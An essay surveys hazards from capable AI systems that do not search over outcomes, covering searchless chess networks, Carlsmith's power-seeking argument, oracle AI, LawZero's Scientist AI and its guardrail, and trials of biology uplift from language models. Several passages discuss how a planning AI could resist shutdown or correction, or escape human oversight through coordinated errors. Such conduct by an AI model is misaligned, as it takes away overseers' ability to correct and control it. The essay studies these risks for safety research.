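# Hazards from capable AI systems that do not search over outcomes

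## What it means for an AI system not to search

Much of the writing on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns systems that consider possible actions, work out where each would lead, and take the one that best serves their objective. Computer scientists call looking through the options "search", and writers on AI risk call a system "consequentialist" when it picks actions for their outcomes. Many AI systems, such as spam filters and weather models, return an output because training shaped them to, and never compare what different outputs would do to the world. How dangerous such systems would be if they were very capable is a separate question, and the answer depends on what "does not search" means, since the phrase rules out less than it seems to.

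In runtime consequentialist search, a running system generates candidate actions, predicts the consequences of each, scores those consequences against an objective, and chooses the action with the best score. A predictor instead returns probabilities or likely continuations, without choosing them for their effects.

### Search and habit on the way to the station

Suppose a driver wants to reach the railway station as soon as possible on a weekday morning. She considers three routes and predicts that the ring road will take 18 minutes (12 km at 40 km/h), the high street 24 minutes (6 km at 15 km/h) and the bridge 16 minutes (8 km at 30 km/h). She scores each route by its time and takes the bridge. Her neighbour, who has driven to the station every weekday for ten years, also takes the bridge, but he does so out of habit, without comparing routes. Someone watching the two cars could not tell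 which driver had calculated.

The drivers behave differently when something changes. If the radio reports that the bridge is shut, she removes it from her options and takes the ring road, even if she has never used it. He drives up to the barrier, unless earlier closures have taught him a habit for that too. They also differ in which routes they might choose. If "along the tram tracks, 9 minutes" is added to her candidates and her score still counts only minutes, she chooses the tram tracks. His habits would not take him there, because he has never driven there in ten years.

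Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) draws a similar contrast between planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and pulling a hand off a hot stove. Carlsmith warns that the distinction quickly becomes unclear, since all complex thought consists of many simpler if-then steps. What a system does can be more or less like planning a trip.

### Three places where search can sit

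*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally for whatever scores high on an objective represented within it. A bottle cap, to use the paper's example, is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching and the cap does none. An AI model can also carry the results of a search done outside it.

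Search happens in training, when a learning algorithm adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, towards settings that score better on the training data. Search can also happen inside the running model, either within a single pass through the network or in reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. It can also happen outside the model, in an outer loop where people, code or institutions repeatedly query the model, select among its answers and act on them.

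"Does not search" rules out only search inside the running model. Training involves search, as it does for practically every modern AI model, and people can still use the model to help them search.

A scaffold is the program code around a model that controls what the model is asked and how its answers are used. If a company ships a model with a scaffold that makes it propose ten plans, grades them and carries out the one with the highest grade, the system searches even if the model does not. It is easy to defend the claim that the model does not search and then rely on the different claim that the system does not.

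### Chess without a search tree

Chess engines such as Stockfish win by examining enormous numbers of move sequences, so chess is a good test of how much skill a system can have without search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) ran this test in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning for every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters.

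A program uses the network to rate each legal move and plays the one with the highest rating. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles had starting positions in the training data, so the network had not simply memorized them. In fast games against humans on Lichess, it reached an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) of 2895, which is grandmaster level.

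The headline result probably overstates the network's strength, since the same network rated only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost games while bots play on, that the two pools of players are hard to compare, and that bots may punish tactical slips more severely. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for networks of this type, because nobody has evaluated one at classical time controls and online ratings run well above over-the-board ones.

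*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) classes the chess program's method as depth-one search, which is partly fair, because a scaffold lists all the legal moves and takes the best. But the network does not trace what happens after a move. It returns a learned estimate of what Stockfish would conclude after tracing it. Because the program had no plan, it drifted between different ways of winning in won positions and sometimes drew or even lost. The team responded by letting Stockfish choose whenever all of the top five moves looked at least 99% winning, so the program relied on a little real search in those positions.

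Later networks did not compare moves one by one. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, built one that picks its move in a single pass. It rates 2374 on the scale where DeepMind's network rates 2299, and uses about one fifty-sixth of the computation. Its training data also came from an engine that searches, Leela Chess Zero. Miłosz and colleagues then improved this network, which had already learned from search, by having it play itself with no tree search in training or in play. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly.

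Search at runtime still makes chess engines much stronger. In the DeepMind team's tournament, Leela's value network alone was rated 2418, and the same engine with 400 simulations per move was rated 2858. With that gap, the stronger side should take about 93% of the points. Leela engines that combine the Chessformer design with search beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments.

Chess is also a closed game with a very strong engine available as a teacher. Ruoss and colleagues treat the dependence on a teacher as a safety advantage, since a network trained this way is unlikely to do much better than the engine that labelled its data. This is a fair argument in favor of searchless systems, but on important tasks outside chess, matching the best available teacher at low cost would already be a considerable capability.

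### Why search gets the blame

Search matters to the argument for catastrophe mainly through instrumental convergence, the claim that the same intermediate steps are useful for very different goals. A driver needs fuel whether heading for the airport or the beach. Similarly, an AI system with ambitious goals would benefit from money, computing power, influence and continued operation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, wrote that an AI "doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you", a line that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) reprinted in order to dispute Yudkowsky's wider case. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could use the atoms in people. Nobody needs to program it to seek resources, because a planner that predicts well enough will find that resources help.

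A search returns the option with the highest score, and anything the score leaves out has no effect on the choice. The more options the system can generate, and the better it predicts their outcomes, the more likely it is to choose something its designers never pictured. A system that has learned from people's usual behavior stays closer to that behavior.

The third worry is resistance to correction. Carlsmith contrasts a misaligned AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. A capable planner whose objective conflicts with ours could predict that we will switch it off and that this will lower its score, and then choose actions that prevent it. He concedes that AI systems that do not seek power may cause a lot of harm, but argues that the power they already have limits that harm and that they will not fight the people trying to stop them. He writes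 that it is hard to see why humans would fail to contain such a problem before it reached an existential scale. Anyone who worries about systems that do not search has to answer this argument, presumably by showing that something other than search can make a system actively resist.

Carlsmith calls the systems he worries about APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. *Strategic awareness* means that those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the game.

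The planning condition is looser than the four steps of search. Carlsmith requires only that a system behave enough like a planner for us to predict what it does by treating it as one. It doesn't need an explicit objective function. A system that can only answer questions may meet the condition if it selects its answers to promote its objectives, but writing an excellent business plan on request isn't enough. His probabilities of catastrophe apply only to APS systems, and he says there are many other ways to worry about AI.

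### Tools and oracles

The idea of keeping the intelligence and dropping the agency dates back to at least 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, the research group Yudkowsky had helped to found. The discussion post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces one of his objections, that the institute neglected the difference between a tool, which works out a plan and shows it to the user, and an agent, which carries the plan out. He wrote that Google Maps plans routes far better than he does but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximize.

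Google Maps does compare routes, however. Karnofsky's tool would still search for plans but would not carry them out, so it differs from a system that does not search at all. Yudkowsky focused on this point in his reply the same year. He recast the proposal as a planning oracle and argued that nobody knew how to build one safely. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that can act only by answering questions. Also in 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways to control such a system in *Thinking Inside the Box*, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that if a tool finds its answers by powerful search, the search may turn up a solution that nobody intended, and the process of managing the search may itself start to look like an agent.

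The essayist Gwern Branwen also objected on economic grounds, arguing in 2016 that even a safe oracle would lose out to agents, since a system that can act does more and does it faster. The blogger Steve disagreed in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, arguing that oracles would be easier to regulate. A rule that advanced AI may only put pixels on a screen is simple, and outside auditors have at least a chance of checking it, while a rule limiting an agent's impact would be blurry from the start. He assumed that someone had already solved the technical problem of building an honest oracle, and a commenter replied that nobody knows how to build an oracle that isn't secretly an agent. In 2022 Steve added a note that the post had errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

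### Systems that plan, and how to tell

The market went the way Gwern expected. The leading AI systems of 2026 plan and act by breaking a task into steps, using software tools, checking the results and trying again. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that laboratories are making models agentic on purpose, because customers want it and investors are excited about it. They cite the research organization METR, which measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The absence of search is therefore either an assumption made for the sake of argument or a design choice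 that someone would have to make despite commercial pressure, as in the Scientist AI proposal for a predictor without goals.

It would also be hard to verify that a system does not search, because a network may learn to look ahead without a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the move-choosing network of the chess engine Leela without its search engine, so that each move came from a single pass through the network. They ran it on 22,500 hard puzzles and, one board square at a time, overwrote its internal state with the state from a slightly altered position. In one layer, overwriting the square where the player's *following* move would land typically cut the network's confidence in the right move by as much as a fall from 50% to 13%, several times the effect of the most influential unrelated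 square. A simple probe could also read that later move from the network's internal state with 92% accuracy.

So a network run without any search code had learned to look ahead. Following one good line does not complete all four steps, which include generating several lines and scoring them. Other work comes closer. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the analysis to longer lines and alternative moves. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found largely parallel internal pathways for different candidate moves, though it calls the computation in such networks "largely opaque".

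Moves can also mislead an observer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines what Leela's network would play at each successive layer and reports 8,648 puzzles where it found the winning move partway through and then played something else. Its look-ahead was working normally, but the late layers overrode the result in favour of safer-looking moves. Pushing the network away from that preference recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. Anyone judging by the moves alone would have concluded that the network had not found the win. Discovering otherwise required full access to its internals and a game with known right answers, and a customer or regulator who can only send questions to a commercial model has neither.

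## A predictor designed to have no goals, and the harms its designers exclude

If nobody can reliably check whether a finished network searches over outcomes, a developer could instead design the training so that nothing in it favours goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has developed this idea in the most detail. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build what he calls the Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no preferences about what happens.

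Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that people can lose control of an AI system only if it has intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world), so removing any one of these should remove most of the danger. Their proposed Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but has no goals, and it has few affordances, since it can only return probabilities. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain the inspiration from physics in *The Scientist AI*, pointing out that gravity pulls an apple to the ground in the same way whoever is sleeping underneath. A good enough simulator of physical laws would predict a great deal, including what people with goals will do, without preferring any outcome.

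### Turning claims into evidence

Language models learn from text that people wrote to persuade, sell or entertain, so they may pick up human drives along with human knowledge. They also have no built-in way to tell a true claim from a popular one. LawZero addresses this with contextualisation, which rewrites every training record so that it is true as written. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat". Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems go in as plain facts. Everything else becomes a record of who said what, where and when. If flat-Earth posts flooded the internet, an ordinary model would become more likely to assert that the Earth is flat, while the Scientist AI should only learn more about the people who post.

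In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) list requirements for contextualisation but give no finished algorithm for it. This is a large gap, because every later step depends on sorting the records correctly. In the question session after Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), an audience member suggested that an attacker who knew the scheme could exploit it to poison the data. Bengio replied that the pipeline would label something as fact only when its truth was known, and would attribute everything else to its source.

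LawZero would then train a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate how likely any statement is, given the rewritten data. The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by updating a prior belief according to how well each hypothesis explains the evidence. Suppose a manufacturer's press release says that a drug lowers blood pressure, that one such drug in five works, and that manufacturers issue a release like this for 90% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that don't. The release then raises the probability that the drug works from 20% to only 27%. If an independent trial then reports a result that is eight times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't, the probability rises to 75%. No record has to state as fact that the drug works, because the training procedure must always include "the drug works" among the possible explanations of the press release, so the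 Predictor has to assign it a probability.

A companion network, the Explainer, generates other statements that might be relevant to a question, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is and averages over them. Each score is the probability that a statement is true and gives no weight to how the answer would affect the world, so this is not runtime consequentialist search, although generating and scoring candidates looks a little like search.

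Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor "honest" in a narrow sense that still allows it to be wrong. Its answers depend on the prior, the data and the available computation, and never on the effects those answers would have.

### Training that never sees the results

Suppose the Predictor gives the drug a 75% chance of working and a hospital buys it. Under consequence invariance, the patients' outcomes must not influence the Predictor's training. The developers may not reward the answer for its results or choose among saved versions of the network by how users fared. This rules out reinforcement learning from human feedback, a usual late stage in making a chatbot, which pushes a model towards answers that human raters like.

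The Predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. The developers may add the hospital's records to the data for a later training run, as ordinary observations, but they may not use the results to choose which Predictor to keep. Read strictly, this rule applies to managers' decisions as well as to code, since a company that scrapped Predictors whose customers did badly would also be selecting for consequences.

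The 2026 paper also states the rule mathematically. It considers every relabelling of future events that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probabilities, such as swapping heads and tails in all future coin tosses. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. The ideal posterior has the same symmetry.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the symmetry with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The released forecast shifts the odds of each move. A predictor with the symmetry cannot steer the number to +5 from every starting point, because any pull towards +5 on one side comes with an equal pull towards −5 on the other. It can steer the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on whether a harmful outcome has equally probable counterparts, and they do not analyse how often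 real harms do. They also leave open how this symmetry relates to the plain rule against using consequences in training.

### A gate on the answers

The Predictor's answers reach the outside world through a scaffold, which includes a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a named harm with and without the answer. It compares the two in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. If the probability of a mass poisoning is 1 in 10,000 without the answer and 3 in 10,000 with it, the log-odds rise by about 1.1. If the limit on the increase is 0.5, the system would withhold the answer.

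This gate is itself a small search over outcomes that chooses between releasing the answer and withholding it. Bengio and colleagues accept this because an auditor can read the gate's criterion in the code but could miss a goal inside the network. The scaffold may also call an untrusted agent and use the Predictor to vet its actions, in which case the whole system is an agent even though the Predictor is not.

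Because the gate judges answers one at a time, a hundred answers that each raise the log-odds of a harm by 0.1 would all pass a limit of 0.5. If the increases added up, a harm with an initial probability of 1 in 10,000 would end at about 69%. The 2026 paper acknowledges that acceptable releases could combine in this way and suggests dividing a fixed risk budget among them, but leaves the details to future work. The gate also relies on the assumption that giving no answer is the cautious choice, which would be false for a doctor who needed a warning.

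### Why a dangerous Predictor should be rare

Even with an honest target, training starts from random settings and only approximates the posterior, so it might stop at a predictor that happens to be dangerous or pass through one on the way. The 2026 paper's central argument is that this is very unlikely. It defines a predictor as dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm above a set limit.

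Escaping human oversight, for example, would require the predictor to underestimate the danger on many questions, in ways that fit together. Otherwise, the guardrail would block the plan. Only a tiny fraction of possible predictors make that pattern of errors, and training doesn't directly favor them because it doesn't use the consequences of predictions.

To get a bound, Bengio and colleagues group the possible predictors by how far their answers fall short of the posterior. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and *C* the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that *R* and *C* are small is harder, and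 the paper supports that with arguments rather than measurements.

One of these concerns a Predictor that acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 healthy users might require 100 wrong safety judgments per user, or 10,000 in all. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all of them would be 10 to the power −20,000. Bengio makes a similar argument about Go in his talk. A random player who needs a hundred good moves in a row, with a 1% chance of making each one, has a chance of about 10 to the power −200 of winning.

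This argument depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. If the Predictor wrongly believed, say, that growing isolation from friends is harmless, it could make all 10,000 errors for that one reason, and their joint probability would be roughly that of the misconception. Bengio and colleagues say that the 1% is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. They expect a shared misconception to conflict with the rest of what the Predictor has learned, making it less accurate, which training would penalize. That seems plausible for a crude mistake but much less clear for a subtle one. They concede in a technical appendix that the rarity can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that training penalizes only slightly.

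The 2025 paper argues separately that the theories the system uses to explain its data are unlikely to contain hidden agendas. A theory's prior probability halves for every extra bit it needs, so ten bits of hidden instructions make it 1,024 times less probable before any data is considered. The theory could make up for this only by explaining the data better, and the authors expect hidden instructions to make its predictions worse.

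### What the proof takes for granted

The argument needs several things to hold at once:

- Contextualisation sorts the records properly, and the network reads statements the way people mean them.
- The prior is neutral, and nobody has engineered the dataset to steer the posterior.
- No training signal depends on the consequences of the Predictor's answers.
- Dangerous predictors are a tiny share of every group before training.
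- Training does not multiply that share by much.
- The ideal posterior, behind the same guardrail, would keep the total risk over a whole deployment below the limit.

The last condition matters because the theorem measures danger by the posterior's own estimate of harm. If the data do not reveal a hazard, the posterior misses it, and a predictor that also misses it counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues call this a separate question that their theorems do not settle.

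A weaker result holds even if training changes the dangerous share. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and then only accuracy and the last condition in the list are needed. But this result guarantees nothing about any particular network trained with finite computation.

Nobody can compute *R* or *C* directly, so Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks and looking for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it. They also suggest checking whether a Predictor gives consistent answers when a statement is paraphrased or translated, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X". The 2026 paper reports no experiments of either kind. The experimental work on LawZero's *Research* page found that existing language models often detect when someone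 disturbs their internal activations, which suggests that a model might be able to tell when it is in training. That work does not test the Scientist AI.

### Whether it can work, and arrive in time

Exact Bayesian inference over statements about the whole world is intractable, and the data are finite. Bengio and colleagues reply that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of data and computation, and that short of this limit the system should use wide safety margins and withhold answers when uncertain. That is a reasonable answer about safety, but it makes the system less useful. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This may be true of the ideal posterior, but it need not hold for a cautious network that often returns no prediction.

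A predictor may also know things that its answers do not reveal, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio does not claim to solve it. He argues that, with enough data and computation, the system will not assert a falsehood with high confidence, though it may still withhold what it knows. He argues that this is enough for a guardrail, which can block anything it is unsure about. When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, he named the meaning of the system's unobserved statements. "This action is harmless" might come to mean something else during training. He has arguments against this, but said he could not completely rule it out.

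Competitors will also want systems that act, run experiments and learn from the results. LawZero's answer is to have the scaffold take the actions and keep the Predictor neutral. This partly meets the demand, since a scaffold can look things up and call other software. But the safety argument doesn't cover training the Predictor itself on feedback from its own actions, which is the kind of training that companies building agents have most reason to use.

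To reduce the risk of arriving too late, the 2025 paper proposes "anytime preparedness", which means pursuing short-term and long-term versions in parallel so that something is always ready. The short-term version is a guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, and the long-term version is a network that LawZero would train from scratch. This plan is sensible, but the 2026 argument explicitly concerns a Predictor that does not start from a pre-trained language model, so it does not cover the short-term version. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with much still to do.

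### The harms outside the safety case

The 2026 argument covers only goals that the Predictor itself might acquire. It excludes people deploying an honest Predictor to do harm, honest and uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and the safety of agentic systems built on the Predictor. LawZero's press release lists the same exclusions. The paper also sets aside adversarial queries and deployments in which several Predictors interact.

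If the argument succeeds, it addresses a large part of Carlsmith's concern, because a system with no stake in the outcome has no reason to resist correction. But it does much less to prevent misuse. The closer the Predictor comes to the posterior, the better its advice is for every user, including those who intend harm, so greater accuracy makes misuse more dangerous.

The 2025 paper warns that a user could exploit the system's theories to design bioweapons, optimize explosives or write propaganda tailored to an electorate. It also warns that a user could turn the system into an agent, on purpose or by accident, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers and reporting back the results. This could happen even though the Predictor has no memory between questions, because the user's program can store what happened earlier.

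For both cases, Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would block questions and answers with too high a chance of harm. They add that technical measures alone cannot deal with these risks, and call for legislation and international treaties. Fornasiere and colleagues also say that access will need to be restricted and regulated, but they are optimistic about a public version. They think it may be enough to let users ask only about facts, and to forbid questions about what agents would do, such as how an expert chemist would synthesize LSD. However, harmful questions are often about facts, such as whether a compound is stable or passes through skin, so most of the protection would have to come from the guardrail.

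Restricting access to a working Predictor reduces casual misuse, but it concentrates a very powerful tool in the hands of whoever grants the access. The 2026 paper lists the concentration of economic or political resources in a single actor among the harms a guardrail could check for, and Bengio says society should decide where the red lines lie, ideally through democracy. In the current design, however, whoever builds the scaffold picks the harm and sets the threshold, so the guardrail gives no protection against an operator who wants that kind of power.

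## Trials of whether question-answering models help novices and experts in biology

LawZero's safety argument does not cover people who misuse honest answers. The harm they could do depends partly on how much the answers help them, which researchers have tried to measure, mostly in biology. The skills used to develop vaccines and gene therapies overlap with those needed to make a dangerous pathogen, and they usually take years of training to acquire.

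### What uplift is and how a trial measures it

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with their other resources alone, such as the internet. To measure it, researchers randomly assign people to two groups, or arms. The control arm can use the internet but no AI, and the other arm can use both. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and the researchers compare the arms on an endpoint chosen in advance, such as the share of people who finish. Random assignment helps keep the comparison fair, because people who choose to use AI may differ in skill or motivation from people who don't.

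If 10 in 100 people succeed with the internet alone and 20 in 100 succeed with both the internet and the model, the uplift is a factor of two, or 10 percentage points. A rise from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100 is also a factor of two, but it adds only one success per 100 people. Most trials report the factor, so it helps to check the success rate without the model.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, are a much cheaper way to test models. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But the model answers these questions alone, and experts wrote them in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, and still has to do the work by hand. In an essay published by METR (2026), a researcher who worked on the largest laboratory trial so far adds that developers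 could use benchmarks to rule out risk while models did worse than experts. Now that models beat experts on most of these tests, a high score doesn't show how much a person would gain from using the model.

The first trials found little benefit from language models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two from 2024. OpenAI compared GPT-4 with internet access alone among 100 participants and found at most a mild gain in accuracy, which could have been due to chance. RAND, an American policy research institute, had people play attackers and found no significant difference between plans written with and without a language model. Both trials assessed written work and used models far weaker than those of 2026.

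### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with their safety classifiers switched off.

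All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they knew which arm they were in. The team then blocked AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries on search pages, and blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each one came from.

The five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid with a pipette, keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The primary endpoint was success at cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production, the core steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

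Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a large hindrance to a large benefit. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain account by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the rates for each task:

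| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The difference in cell culture came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture against 63% of the control group, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

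The trial was too small to show whether AI helps a little or not at all. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A doubling would have raised the share of people who finished from the control group's 6.6% to about 12%, and the trial would probably have missed an increase of that size. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which makes a very large effect unlikely.

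Because so few people finished, the researchers afterwards added an analysis that combined all five tasks in one statistical model, allowing for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true factor is above one. This analysis uses the data better than the primary endpoint does, but it was not planned in advance, so its result is a reasonable estimate rather than a confirmed finding.

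The intermediate steps give the most consistent evidence of help. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps. At every step except the last one of DNA assembly, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group succeeded. The steps within a task are not independent, since anyone who reaches the fifth has passed the first four. A statistical model that treats each person's progress through a task as a single result still gives an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The trial lasted only eight weeks, and someone with a year might turn that progress into a finished product.

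### Where the help ran out

The AI group averaged 23 prompts a day. They got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled with DNA assembly, where the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. They made their first requests for materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This makes sense for skills that are easier to show than to describe, such as keeping a sample sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

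Some participants may have used the models badly. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failing experiment is an obvious way to ask for help. But the people who used AI most did no better at cell culture than those who used it least. The four hours of training may not have been enough, and Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not know enough biology to recognise a bad answer or think of the next question.

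The setting also differed from a real attacker's. The laboratory was already equipped, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But an attacker might have better tools around the model and more practice with it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the study and had a seat on its advisory board. The team consulted it on parts of the design, but it had no authority over the study.

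The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for forecasts before the results were known. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. So part of the error was about novices rather than AI, because the virologists overestimated how easily beginners could learn their trade.

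### The same generation of models, on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got a very different result in the same month. Their participants worked on eight sets of questions and computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, with no laboratory work. The subjects included troubleshooting experiments and designing pieces of DNA, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest set.

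Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English, philosophy and political science. Over two months they answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience worked on the long technical problems, usually one each, with or without AI.

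People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI had also answered four of the question sets, and novices using AI outscored them on three, even though the questions were in the experts' own subject. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

When the researchers gave the questions directly to the models, the models often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices must have been asking the wrong things or overruling good answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most participants did not use the models as well as they could have. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they needed, despite the models' safeguards.

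This trial also has weaknesses. Most of the question sets relied on only ten people, and some participants had previously worked on evaluating language models, which would make them better than average at using one. All participants knew which condition they were in. A few found some of the public questions posted online, and the team cut one question set short as a result. In one of the long problems, all participants received a key research paper at the start. Scale AI, which led the study, thinks this explains why AI helped less on that problem, since the paper already provided much of the help that a model would otherwise give.

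### Why the two trials disagree

The two trials measured different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers, which a language model can produce directly. Hong and colleagues counted living cells, assembled DNA and finished virus, which people have to make by hand. The models do not explain the difference in results, because both trials used the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The gap between the intervals is also very small, since the laboratory interval ends at 2.62 and the computer-based one begins at 2.63.

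A high baseline also limits the factor by which help can raise a success rate. If 55% of a control group can already keep cells alive, that factor is at most 1.8. It can be much larger on hard questions where untrained people score close to zero. The laboratory trial's primary endpoint also had a low baseline, but there the obstacle was DNA assembly, which at most 18% of either group managed and on which the models' advice was worst. The endpoint required all three core steps, so better results in cell culture could not make up for failures in DNA assembly.

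The trials are compatible. A mid-2025 model could help a novice answer written questions nearly as well as an expert, but could bring the novice's laboratory results only a little closer to an expert's. Which of the two matters more depends on what the person lacks. Someone with good laboratory skills but without specialised knowledge might gain much more than the 153 beginners in Massachusetts did, but neither trial tested anyone like that.

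### Trials with experts

Most of the published numbers on experts come from trials run by AI developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven companies and listed such a trial for only one, Anthropic, with groups of eight to ten people. Anthropic publishes its results in system cards, the long reports released with its new models. Outside contractors do some of the design and grading, but Anthropic runs the trials on its own products and decides which results count as notable.

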